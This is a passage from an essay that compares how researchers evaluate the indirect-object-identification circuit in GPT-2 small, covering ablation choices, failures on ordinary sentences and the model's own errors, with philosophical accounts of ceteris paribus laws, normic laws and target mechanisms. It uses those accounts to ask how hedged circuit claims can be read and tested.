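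S2 hacking shows how an ablation can change the task on new prompts. The choice of ablation matters on the original prompts too. Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit and its templates, and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Replace activations with those from one three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower |
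| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the average over a larger set of three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
| Compute the ratio for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the fairest test of their hypothesis ablates edges at specific positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the original study might have found a different circuit and a different algorithm if it had used another method.

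The scores also varied a lot between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably on prompts where the model's own logit difference was close to zero. One response is to study circuits prompt by prompt, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does with sentences from the same 15 templates.

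Miller and colleagues give an example in which two ablations give different results and both are right. Their model is a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its designers compiled it from a known program instead of training it, so the correct circuit is known. One edge carries only the position of each token. Since the positions are the same in every input, swapping in activations from another input changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero removes the position information, and the model fails. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

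Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit to evaluate search methods that swapped in activations from other inputs, and had concluded that the methods missed edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the reference circuit and the search, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. The choice of ablation also affects what belongs in the IOI circuit, because the circuit has to include the decision to output a name only under zero ablation.

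This sensitivity isn't limited to GPT-2 small. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally ablates circuits with activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in two newer models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The effect seems to grow with the share of edges ablated, so it would be worse for small circuits.

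Better methods can reduce the problem in some cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the IOI backup heads with four kinds of replacement value. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave scores from 0.60 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which accounts for other ablated heads, scored from 0.94 to 0.97 across all four.

### Failures on ordinary sentences

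In their search for worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired clean and corrupted sentences freely, so the object and place could differ within a pair. Replacement activations chosen this way might seem an unfair test of the circuit. They defend the choice on the grounds that neither word should matter under the three-step account, but they also repeated the search with the original pairing, which keeps these words the same for IOI and limits the differences in the other two tasks. The table gives the KL divergences from both searches.

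| Circuit | Average, free pairing | Average, original pairing | Worst case, free pairing | Worst case, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 0.59 | 14.64 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 | 12.07 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 | 5.31 | 0.60 |

Most of the IOI circuit's average divergence came from the free pairing, so the objection is partly justified. But under the original pairing, the worst case is still more than 15 standard deviations above the average, and the failures are more relevant to the task. With free pairing, the circuit's top answer was "them" in eight of the ten worst cases and the right name in the other two. With the original pairing, the circuit gave the wrong name in all ten of the worst cases listed, while the model gave the right one. For example, after "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model's top answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob".

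Romantic objects are common here too, with a kiss, a necklace or a ring in eight of the ten sentences. All ten start with two people who "had a lot of fun" somewhere. Ten cases are too few to establish a cause, but they suggest that the circuit's failures cluster on particular wordings.

The docstring circuit's worst answers under the original pairing were usually parameters that had already appeared in the function. The greater-than circuit matched the model much more closely. On a prompt about sanctions that started in 1520, the model's top answer was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both are valid end years, and the task is more forgiving because any later year is correct. But an average divergence of 0.08 and a worst case of 0.60 show that a circuit from a template dataset can track the model closely across that dataset.

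### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small also gets some of the original IOI prompts wrong, and an account of how it chooses a name should cover those too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 prompts from the 15 templates, of which the model got 884 wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other prompts the model got wrong, the circuit chose the correct name.

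The model errs so rarely that the circuit still agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts, and the circuit's normalized faithfulness is 0.956. Ablating with activations from a single three-name sentence instead raises agreement on the model's errors to 40.6%, but lowers agreement on its correct answers to 91.2% and faithfulness to 0.644.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's errors with correct answers it had reached by an equally narrow margin, and the circuit still matched the correct answers more often. So the mismatch on errors doesn't arise only because they are close calls that any small disturbance could flip.

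The missing computation was largely recoverable. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to restore and chose 63, each at a particular token position. Adding them to the original 26 more than tripled the circuit's size. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, compared with 14.2% for the original, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

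Zhang and colleagues then examined the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, which changes how the S-inhibition heads respond to the repeated name. When they replaced that information with its value for the word "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they made the same replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

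This somewhat supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's guess that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to certain objects. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters, and their analysis covers a few errors in one model. But if the object affects the answer at all, the three-step account is incomplete even on its own templates. That would make the account false if it was meant to hold for every sentence rather than only for the typical one.

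## Laws with exceptions in the special sciences

The three-step account of the IOI circuit may have exceptions even on its own templates, but many accepted generalizations in other sciences have exceptions too. When the price of a good rises, people buy less of it, unless they expect a shortage and start hoarding. People do what they believe will get them what they want, unless they want something else more. According to Mendel's law of segregation, a parent passes on only one of its two versions of a gene to each offspring, and each version should reach about half the offspring. But Waters, a philosopher of biology, notes that some sexually reproducing organisms don't pass on all their genes in Mendelian ratios.

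The special sciences are the fields outside fundamental physics, such as economics, psychology and biology. Generalizations in these fields often come with the phrase "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), the economist William Petty was probably the first to use the phrase in an English publication. He argued in 1662 that, other things being equal, corn would cost twice as much silver if new mines made silver twice as easy to get. A hedged generalization like this one allows exceptions that it doesn't fully list. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about what hedged generalizations mean and whether anyone can test them.

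### Falsity or triviality

The main difficulty is a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange formulated in 1993. The statement "when the price of a good rises, people buy less of it" is false if read strictly, because people sometimes buy more. Earman and Roberts (1999) use a similar example in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* to explain why listing the exceptions doesn't help much. One could add "unless buyers are hoarding", then "unless their incomes have risen", but the list is unlikely ever to be complete. Adding "unless something interferes" covers every exception, but if "interferes" only means "stops people from buying less", the statement amounts to "people buy less unless they don't", which is true whatever happens.

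Many philosophers were unwilling to accept that these statements are false and stop calling them laws. They thought a scientific explanation has to cite a law, and economics and biology plainly do explain things. They therefore needed hedged laws that were neither false nor empty.

Lange credited the dilemma to Carl Hempel, but Earman and Roberts argue that Hempel was making a different point. Hempel's example was predicting the orbits of the planets from Newton's law of gravitation. The prediction assumes that no other significant forces act on the planets. If a magnetic force disturbed an orbit, the prediction would fail, but the law would still be true, because it gives only the gravitational force. The assumption is a condition for applying the law, whereas the price generalization is itself false without its hedge. Earman and Roberts conclude that the laws of fundamental physics need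 no hedges, although others, notably Nancy Cartwright, think they do.

### What a hedge can mean

Schurz (2002), in *Ceteris paribus laws*, distinguishes comparative hedges from exclusive ones. A comparative hedge requires other factors to stay the same. For example, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to have an accident, other things being equal. An exclusive hedge requires disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, people try to do what they think will get them what they want" excludes anything that makes people behave irrationally. Holding these factors constant isn't enough, because someone who is delirious throughout may never act as the generalization predicts. The price generalization needs both kinds of hedge, because incomes and the prices of rival goods have to stay the same and buyers must not be hoarding.

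In *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014), Schurz states the difference more exactly. Let Z stand for all the other factors. A purely comparative law holds at every value of Z, as long as Z doesn't change during the comparison. An exclusive generalization has to hold only at some values of Z, the ones where other things are "right", so it is a much weaker claim unless one knows which values those are.

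Comparative hedges are also easier to test. Researchers can divide a sample at random, raise the factor of interest in one group and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, apart from chance differences, so researchers don't need to list the other factors. But the experiment strictly confirms the law only for the population sampled. The intervention may also have side effects. For example, a new teaching method might outperform an old one simply because its novelty motivates the teachers. And few comparative laws hold at every value of Z. Even the one about alcohol assumes psychologically normal drivers, so it needs an exclusive hedge as well.

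Exclusive hedges can be definite or indefinite. A definite hedge stands for a list of exceptions that one could write out. Lange's example is the law that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the change in temperature. The law fails if somebody hammers on one end of the bar or encases it in a rigid material, and the list of such cases looks endless. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) reply in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* that a single condition from physics replaces the list, namely that no external stresses act on the bar. They call this kind of hedge "lazy" because physicists could spell it out but don't.

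The hedge in "Other things being equal, birds can fly" is indefinite because no finite list covers everything that can stop a bird from flying, such as injury, disease or oil on the feathers. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, reports that some writers think an exact statement of such a regularity would have to be infinitely long. One response is to read the hedge as "normally", which makes the statement what Schurz calls a normic law, but most of the debate has been about whether an indefinite hedge can be defended in some other way.

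### Completer accounts

Jerry Fodor wanted to defend the laws of psychology. He agreed that psychologists can't list all the exceptions in psychological terms, since some of them involve things like brain damage. But he thought that a more basic science could supply what was missing. In outline, his first proposal runs:

1. Many different physical states of the brain can realize the same psychological state, such as thirst.
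2. A physical state rarely guarantees the behaviour that the law predicts. Together with some further condition, which Fodor calls a completer, it may do so. The completer must not guarantee the behaviour by itself.
3. Neurology or physics could describe the completer, at least in principle, even if psychology can't.
4. "Other things being equal, A leads to B" is therefore true if every physical state that realizes A has a completer for B.

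Stephen Schiffer objected to the last step because, if thirst has very many physical realizations, some of them probably have no completer for a given behaviour. Fodor accepted this and relaxed the condition, allowing a realization to lack a completer for one law if it had completers for enough other laws about the same psychological state.

Mott then showed that the relaxed condition counts absurd laws as true, such as "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt". Perhaps no brain state that realizes thirst has a completer for eating salt, but each probably has completers for many genuine laws about thirst, which is enough to satisfy the condition. Silverberg proposed also requiring that sufficiently many realizations of thirst have completers for eating salt. This excludes Mott's example, but Silverberg complained that "sufficiently many" is as vague as the hedge it is meant to explain.

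Daniel Hausman's version, designed mainly for economics, relies on context. When economists say that demand rises if the price falls, their readers know from the context to assume, roughly, that tastes and the prices of other goods stay the same. A hedged law is true if adding the condition from the context makes it strictly true.

This describes how economists talk fairly well, but Earman and Roberts doubt that it gives a strict law. Economic terms can't exclude every physical event that might upset a market, and it is hard to believe that an economic context specifies a condition in physics. They also point out that the completing condition might hold only rarely, in which case the law would be true but of little use to economists.

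Completers can also be too easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from James Woodward, "all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared". For any value of n, some combination of forces would give a charged particle that acceleration. So on Fodor's and Hausman's accounts, the statement is a true hedged law for every value of n.

### Independent explanations and tendencies

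Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey did not try to complete the law in advance. They compared a hedge to a cheque, because anyone who asserts a hedged law promises to explain its exceptions when they turn up. If people buy more of a good after its price rises, an economist can't just say that something interfered. News of a shortage would be a better answer, because it would also explain other things, such as why shops started rationing.

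As Earman and Roberts set out the proposal, "other things being equal, A leads to B" is true and not empty if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are the kinds of property that can appear in laws.
2. Whenever A occurs without B, some independent fact explains why B is missing. The fact counts as independent only if it also explains something else.
3. In at least one case, either A and the law together explain why B occurs, or an independent fact explains why B is missing.

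These conditions exclude excuses invented to protect a theory, but they still allow laws that nobody believes. Earman and Roberts's example is "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. The same is true of every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the law meets the conditions. Earman, Roberts and Smith give a similar example, "other things being equal, white substances are safe to eat". Chemistry can explain why any given white poison is dangerous.

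Pietroski and Rey's conditions don't require A to be relevant to B. They could add that requirement, but Earman and Roberts suspect that explaining what makes A relevant to B would already require the notion of a hedged law. Schurz proved that if an outcome always has an independently identifiable deterministic cause, almost any unrelated condition will lead to it "other things being equal" by Pietroski and Rey's standard.

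Another way to deal with exceptions is to reinterpret laws as claims about tendencies. John Stuart Mill held that a rising balloon is no exception to the law about falling bodies, because the real law is that heavy bodies tend to fall. The balloon has this tendency too, but the air's upward push is stronger. This approach works well in mechanics, where physicists know how forces combine. Without such knowledge, a tendency doesn't explain what happened, because other factors may have outweighed it. The meaning of "tends to" is also unclear until somebody specifies when the tendency shows itself, which requires the same missing list of conditions.

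### The case against hedged laws

Earman, Roberts and Smith conclude that there are no hedged laws. They think it may be possible to make sense of hedged statements without a full definition, so their main objection is that nobody can test them. Applied to the price example, the argument runs:

1. A testable hypothesis has to yield some prediction, perhaps a statistical one, when combined with other assumptions.
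2. "Other things being equal, people buy less when the price rises" yields no prediction about a particular price rise. Other things may not be equal, and the statement doesn't indicate how often that happens.
3. Assuming that other things are equal this time would yield a prediction. If researchers can check the assumption, they can write it into the generalization and drop the hedge.
4. If they can't check it, the test relies on an untestable assumption, so it isn't an honest test.

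Defenders reply that a strong correlation in a large population supports a hedged law. Earman and colleagues answer that it supports a precise statistical claim about that population, and that the hedged law adds no prediction. The same answer applies to experiments on comparative laws, but it is a weaker objection there because a randomized experiment tests whether changing one factor changes another, though only in one population at a time.

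Earman and colleagues accept that scientists can keep using hedged statements. Suppose an oncologist claims that, other things being equal, smoking causes cancer. She may have found that smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, and that compounds in tobacco smoke turn cells cancerous in the laboratory. Both findings are precise and testable. On one view that Earman and colleagues suggest, the hedged statement is a convenient abbreviation for such findings, not a further law.

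Lange thinks the argument requires hedges to be more explicit than they need to be. In his view, scientists in a field share an understanding of what counts as interference, and this gives a hedge its meaning even if nobody can write it all down. Someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, and then adds a new excuse after each failure, can't appeal to any such shared understanding. Earman and Roberts object that a whole community could quietly change what it counts as interference to fit new data. They want to know what a law excludes before anyone tests it, partly because astrologers also claim expert knowledge of when their rules apply.

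Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris Paribus Laws?*, gives an example of how a field's interests limit what it has to list. The area law of island biogeography relates the number of species S on an island to its area A:

$$S = cA^z$$

Here c and z are positive constants for a given group of species and islands. The law wouldn't hold for chickens that farmers breed in crowded sheds, but biogeographers aren't trying to explain farms, so they don't count this as a failure. Economists can likewise ignore comets that wipe out all life, because comets hardly ever interfere with markets. A field's interests can also extend a law's range. Lange argues that the area law would still hold if birds had organs that weakened gravity's pull, although such organs would violate a law of physics.

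Earman and Roberts had themselves proposed a more definite reading of hedges in 1999. On this reading, a hedged law is approximately true in most of its intended applications, and researchers can't systematically produce violations with the techniques of their field. Such a law has a clear meaning only if researchers specify what counts as approximately true and which applications they intend.

### Woodward's invariance

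Earman, Roberts and Smith suspected that the weakest assumption in the debate was that explanations require laws, and they welcomed Woodward's attempt to do without it. In *There Is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), Woodward calls the major analyses of hedged laws "complete failures". His alternative, set out earlier in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), is that a generalization can explain if it is invariant, meaning it would still hold under some relevant range of changes.

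The changes that matter most are interventions. An intervention sets a variable X to a new value, disconnects X from its usual causes, and affects other variables only through X. A generalization Y = f(X) is invariant if, for at least two values of X, setting X to that value by an intervention would give Y the value that f predicts. The intervention doesn't have to be something a person could do.

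Suppose each extra litre of water a week, from 1 litre up to 5, adds 2 centimetres of growth to a certain plant in a certain soil. Beyond 5 litres, the roots start to rot. A gardener can test this rule by raising the amount from 2 litres to 4 and checking whether the plant grows 4 centimetres more. The rule also helps explain the plant's size, because we can use it to work out how much smaller the plant would have been with less water. It can still explain the plant's growth at 4 litres even though it fails at 10.

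"All gold spheres are less than a mile wide" is also true, as far as anyone knows, but it isn't invariant in this sense. Turning a larger sphere into gold wouldn't make it shrink. The statement therefore doesn't explain the size of any gold sphere, even though it has no known exceptions.

Invariance comes in degrees. A watering rule that holds from 1 to 5 litres is more invariant than one that holds only from 2 to 3. How much invariance researchers need depends on what they want to explain. Economists expect rational choice theory to hold when prices, incentives or people's information change. Brain surgery or drugs might stop people from behaving as the theory predicts, but economists rarely care, because such cases are too uncommon to affect most markets.

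With a stated range, the plant rule avoids both sides of the dilemma. It makes a definite prediction between 1 and 5 litres, so it isn't empty, and failures at 10 litres don't make it false. "Other things being equal, more water means more growth" leaves readers to guess where the prediction stops. But someone has to find the range. Tests at 2 and 4 litres show that the rule is invariant, but not how far its range extends.

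### Stability and strength

Mitchell also rejects a sharp division between laws and accidents. Several philosophers of biology had argued that biological generalizations can't be laws because they are contingent, meaning that evolution could have produced something else. Mitchell replies in *Pragmatic Laws* that we should judge generalizations by their role in justifying expectations. Some justify expectations over a wider range of conditions than others.

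In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Mitchell (2000) compares generalizations by their stability, strength and abstractness. Roughly, stability is how widely and durably the conditions for a relation hold, and strength is how reliably one thing follows from another when they do. A relation can have one without the other. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer in populations all over the world, but most smokers never get the disease, so the relation is stable but fairly weak. A shop's pricing software might follow its rule without fail until somebody updates it, which would make the relation strong but unstable.

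Woodward replies to this kind of view in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, whose subtitle describes invariance as "the kind of stability that matters". Two quantities can stay correlated for centuries because they share a lasting cause. The correlation would be very useful for prediction, but it wouldn't explain anything in Woodward's sense, because intervening on one quantity would leave the other unchanged.

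### What an explicit range leaves open

Woodward's basic test concerns only the variables in the generalization, so it doesn't require the relation to hold when background conditions such as soil, light or temperature change. The watering rule could pass in one greenhouse and fail in every other. A useful statement of its range therefore has to cover background conditions as well as amounts of water, and nobody can list all of those conditions. Researchers can at least name the conditions they have varied, which reduces the problem of the endless list but doesn't solve it.

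The sizes of two ranges are also hard to compare. Imbert (2013), who criticizes Woodward's account of relevance, says that Woodward judges an explanation's depth by the size of the domain over which its generalization is invariant. But one watering rule might hold for many amounts of water in a single soil, and another for a few amounts in every soil. Which rule has the larger domain depends on how one counts, or on what the gardener needs.

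Lange's more basic objection, in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood* (1999), is that the invariance of a law differs in kind from that of an accident, so the two don't lie on a single scale. He later argued that Woodward's test is too weak to separate laws from accidents, and therefore can't account for the special explanatory power of laws. Woodward could accept part of this, since he doesn't think explanations need laws. But he still has to show that passing his test is enough to make a generalization explanatory.

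*A Theory of Causation in the Social and Biological Sciences* argues that the notion of a possible intervention, on which the test depends, is either unnecessary or leads to wrong conclusions about what would happen under an intervention. The objection matters most where nobody can carry out the intervention, as in much of economic history. It matters less for the plant, since the gardener can change the amount of water and measure the growth.

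Woodward allows that an invariant generalization can have exceptions even within its range. For example, some plants that get 4 litres of water will die of a fungus. A gardener who knows the range still doesn't know how many plants will fail or by how much, so those figures have to be stated separately.

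## Three ways to read a hedged circuit claim

"These heads implement indirect object identification" has the same grammatical form as "ravens are black". Both are generics, general statements without a word such as "all" or "most", and people accept many generics despite exceptions. A raven bleached white doesn't make anyone give up "ravens are black". Bernhard Nickel argues that generics are the most natural way to express hedged laws. If circuit claims are hedged in the same way, they needn't be refuted when the heads fail on a few sentences, but it has to be clear which failures would refute them.

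A claim can allow exceptions because something interfered, because it describes only what normally happens, or because it concerns one mechanism and a different one was at work. Yet Fenton-Glynn observes that philosophers often treat having exceptions and holding ceteris paribus as the same thing. The table applies the three readings to the claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by suppressing the repeated name, using the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Applying them to circuits is an extrapolation, because the philosophers who developed them were writing about ravens, stars and economies.

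| Reading | The claim is true if | What would refute it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus | The heads choose the name in the stated way on every relevant sentence that contains no interfering factor | A sentence with no interfering factor on which they don't | A description of the interfering factors that doesn't depend on whether the claim fails |
| Normic | The heads choose the name in the stated way on most relevant sentences | Failure on most of a representative sample | How often each kind of sentence occurs |
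| Local mechanism | The mechanism that chooses the name on the original templates works in the stated way whenever its operating conditions hold | The discovery that this mechanism works in some other way | Interventions that reveal the mechanism, and a test for whether a new sentence engages the same one |

### Can anyone list the interfering factors?

On the ceteris paribus reading, the heads in the IOI circuit identify the indirect object unless something interferes. This claim is empty unless researchers describe the interfering factors independently of the failures they are meant to explain. These factors might be features of the sentence, such as an extra repetition of a name, or heads outside the circuit that change the answer.

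A neural network seems ideal for making such a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know all of a model's weights, can compute its output on any input and can repeat every experiment exactly. They can also change any activation as precisely as they like. An economist has to allow for wars and hoarding, but GPT-2 small's output depends only on its input and weights. Besides the 26 heads in the circuit, the model has just 118 other heads and 12 MLP blocks.

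But all of these components run on every sentence, so interference must depend on what they contribute on a particular sentence. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives more than 10^70 possible sequences of 15 tokens, far too many to check.

The 15 templates, with two name orders, 9,900 ordered pairs of names, 20 places and 20 objects, generate at most about 119 million sentences. One modern GPU could probably run a model as small as GPT-2 small on all of them within a day. Researchers could therefore list every exception on the templates, though not in English generally.

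Even a complete list of failures doesn't identify the interfering factors. The 884 errors that Zhang and colleagues collected became informative only when they traced some of them to heads outside the circuit. This finding fits the ceteris paribus reading fairly well, because the isolated circuit chose the right name on most of those prompts. One could describe the extra heads as interfering with a sound circuit, so that the hedge covers the errors, or as parts of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues missed, so that the errors count against the claim. The experiment doesn't settle which description is right.

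Strevens suggests specifying what must go right instead of listing everything that might go wrong. The condition about external stresses does this for the heated metal bar. For the IOI circuit, the condition might be that no head outside the circuit changes the S-inhibition heads' output by more than some small amount. That would cover kisses, necklaces and any other object with the same effect.

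Researchers could check this condition on any sentence, but only by running the model, so it wouldn't help them predict from the wording alone whether the claim applies. The condition also has to be specific, because one like "nothing outside the circuit affects the answer" would exclude every counterexample in which another component matters.

An incomplete list of interferers may not be a serious problem. Kowalenko (2011) argues, using the example of nutrition studies, that hedged generalizations drawn from large and varied sets of observations can be tested even if no model could include every possible interferer. But a ceteris paribus claim doesn't imply that interference is rare. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "other things being equal, there are no clouds in the sky", which on this reading could be true even where it is nearly always cloudy.

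### What normally happens

A normic law has the form "if A, then normally B". In *What is ‘Normal’?*, Schurz (2001) argues that such laws are common in everyday life and in the life and social sciences. For example, governments normally try to keep their country's economy intact. In Schurz's view, a normic law gives no exact figure but implies that most As are Bs, which makes it testable.

Some philosophers deny that "normal" implies "frequent", because they think it can also mean what is typical or what something is supposed to do. In this sense, it is normal for sperm to fertilize eggs, even though very few do. *Statistical and Non-Statistical Normality* (2013) sides with Schurz and argues that any descriptive account of normality must imply a majority.

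Schurz bases the connection on evolution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Living things must stay within a certain range of states to survive, and they have regulatory mechanisms that keep them there.
2. These mechanisms sometimes fail, so laws about living things have exceptions.
3. If the mechanisms failed most of the time, the organisms would not have survived.
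4. What is normal for an organism is therefore also what happens in most cases, at least over most of its evolutionary history.

Schurz extends this argument to cultural evolution. One of his examples of a normic law is "turning the ignition key normally turns on the engine of my car".

He doesn't apply it to neural networks, but training might provide a similar connection. Because training reduces a model's average error in predicting text, it would tend to change any heads that made the predictions worse whenever they were active. So we might expect a trained circuit to do its job in normal conditions, not only in rare ones.

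This analogy is only partly convincing. A component can reduce the average error without helping in most cases. Suppose a head lowers the error by 1.0 on 1% of tokens and raises it by 0.005 on the other 99%. The average error falls by about 0.005, so training would favour this head even though it does slight harm almost everywhere. (Sperm pose a similar problem for the evolutionary argument, since a species can survive although nearly all of them fail.)

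Training also acts on the whole model's output. If GPT-2 small normally names the right person, that may be because training favoured right answers, but it doesn't follow that these 26 heads normally produce them, because a different mechanism with the same answers would reduce the error just as well. Any connection between "normal" and "frequent" holds only for text like GPT-2 small's training data, which came from web pages.

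A template dataset, however large, can't show how common each kind of sentence is in ordinary text, because its designers choose the frequencies. In the original IOI prompts, the two names never both repeat. Suppose the three-step account holds when one name repeats but fails when both do. The normic claim is then true if sentences with one repeated name form a large majority of the relevant sentences in ordinary text, and false if they are a minority.

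Normic claims also support only provisional conclusions. Someone who knows an animal is a bird can infer that it probably flies, but should withdraw that conclusion after learning it is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and Schurz thinks normic laws require either this kind of logic or a probabilistic treatment. A researcher who uses the three-step account to make a prediction about a new sentence should likewise withdraw it after learning that both names repeat.

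Schurz contrasts normic laws with idealizations in physics. An ideal planet is a point mass with only one force acting on it, and no such planet exists. Normal birds do exist, and their complexity is what enables them to fly. An isolated circuit is more like the ideal planet, because researchers obtain it by overwriting the rest of the network. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't establish a normic claim about what the heads do in the intact model.

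### One mechanism and its operating conditions

According to Strevens, a causal hypothesis usually concerns one particular mechanism, which he calls the target mechanism. On his account, "other things being equal, F brings about G" means that F brings about G through the target mechanism whenever the mechanism's operating conditions hold. These conditions require that everything the mechanism needs is present, that nothing disrupts it and that nothing undoes its effect afterwards. Scientists can state a true hypothesis of this kind without knowing all the conditions.

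For example, suppose biologists find a population of grey ravens and conclude that "ravens are black" is false. They later discover that a pollutant had blocked the birds' pigmentation. Strevens thinks they would then decide that the grey ravens had never been relevant, because the hypothesis was about the natural colouring mechanism.

A hypothesis can even concern a mechanism that nobody understands. In 1912, Henrietta Leavitt described a relation between brightness and period in certain variable stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, though nobody knew why these stars varied. Strevens interprets her hypothesis as covering all stars that vary by the same mechanism as the ones she studied. This interpretation works only if the original group is well defined and nearly all of its members share one mechanism. Whether another star shares that mechanism must also be a fact that doesn't depend on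 what astronomers believe.

For the IOI claim, sentences from the 15 templates can serve the same role as Leavitt's stars. The claim is then about whatever mechanism selects the name on those sentences. If GPT-2 small answers some other sentence by continuing a repeated phrase, that sentence isn't a counterexample, just as a star that varies for a different reason isn't a counterexample to Leavitt's claim. This reading is probably the closest of the three to what circuit researchers mean, since they run experiments to find out how a model produces its answer.

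The hedged claim isn't trivial, because evidence could still show it to be false. Researchers could find that the heads rely on something other than repetition even on the original templates, just as biologists could have found that healthy ravens are naturally grey.

Finding some other mechanism that fits the claim does not make it true either. Strevens's example is the post-war hypothesis that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. One mechanism does have that effect, provided people's expectations of inflation stay constant. But the economists meant the mechanisms that actually drove Western economies, in which expectations could easily change, so their hypothesis was false. Similarly, S2 hacking makes the isolated circuit fit the claim when both names repeat, but the claim was about the intact model.

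The hardest part is deciding whether two sentences engage the same mechanism. By Strevens's criterion, they do if they have the same causal explanation. Two stars can differ in size and composition and still vary in brightness for the same reason, because those differences don't matter to the explanation. The criterion requires explanatory relevance to be largely independent of a particular researcher's interests.

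In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on the researchers' aims. The two views are compatible if researchers choose a level of detail first. For instance, the circuit for DoubleIO prompts has the same heads as the circuit for the original prompts, but ten more edges. Whether the two circuits count as the same mechanism depends on whether the claim is about heads or edges.

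A claim may also fail to pick out a single mechanism. Strevens gives the example of researchers who claim that "diabetes causes high blood sugar" without knowing that their patients have two different diseases. In type 1 diabetes the body can't produce insulin, while in type 2 the cells can't use it effectively. He thinks such a hypothesis can still be useful. But he considers "hysteria causes insomnia" defective, though not false, because the supposed symptoms of hysteria had many unrelated causes and the hypothesis therefore has no target mechanism. A circuit claim could have either problem if the sentences in its dataset look alike to researchers but the model processes them differently.

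### Must a mechanism be regular?

On Strevens's account, a hypothesis can be true even if its mechanism seldom operates. For example, a sperm is almost certain to fertilize the egg when conditions are right, but they seldom are. He therefore thinks people should choose between "all", "most" and "some" according to how often the unstated conditions hold.

Philosophers disagree about whether something so irregular counts as a mechanism. Holly Andersen argues that mechanisms must be regular, because otherwise they couldn't support the generalizations used in scientific explanations. She allows for several kinds and degrees of regularity. Carl Craver and Marie Kaiser accept that sciences of mechanisms use generalizations, but they reject an argument that all causal claims require laws. Williams and colleagues define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organized to produce or maintain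 a phenomenon, a definition that doesn't explicitly require regularity.

A neural network is always regular on repeats of the same sentence, because the same sentence always produces the same activations. The disagreement matters for regularity across different sentences. Suppose some heads identify the indirect object in only a handful of sentences. If mechanisms must be regular across sentences, these heads aren't a mechanism for indirect object identification. Otherwise, they are a mechanism with a very small domain. The experimental results are the same either way, so reporting how often the heads work this way is more useful than arguing about the word "mechanism".

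### The repeated-name prompts

The three readings give different verdicts on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, where GPT-2 small still tends to favour "Mary" although both names repeat.

| Reading | Verdict on the three-step account | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus | Not refuted if the extra repetition is an interfering factor, refuted otherwise | Whether there is independent evidence of interference |
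| Normic | Undecided | How often both names repeat in ordinary text |
| Local mechanism | Unaffected if the mechanism requires that only one name repeats, otherwise false or incomplete | Whether whatever singles out John on these prompts also operates on the original ones |

The mixed signal that reduces Mary's lead is some independent evidence of interference. But interference normally explains why an effect is missing, and here the model still tends to predict the right name. Treating the extra repetition as interference protects the three-step account from refutation but doesn't explain why the model succeeds.

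On the local-mechanism reading, evidence that the circuit generalizes can count against the three-step account. Nainani and colleagues found that the same heads had the largest effects on the new prompts. The more confident we are that the new prompts engage the same mechanism, the harder it is to dismiss them as irrelevant. If the mechanism is the same, it has some way to distinguish two repeated names that the three-step account leaves out.

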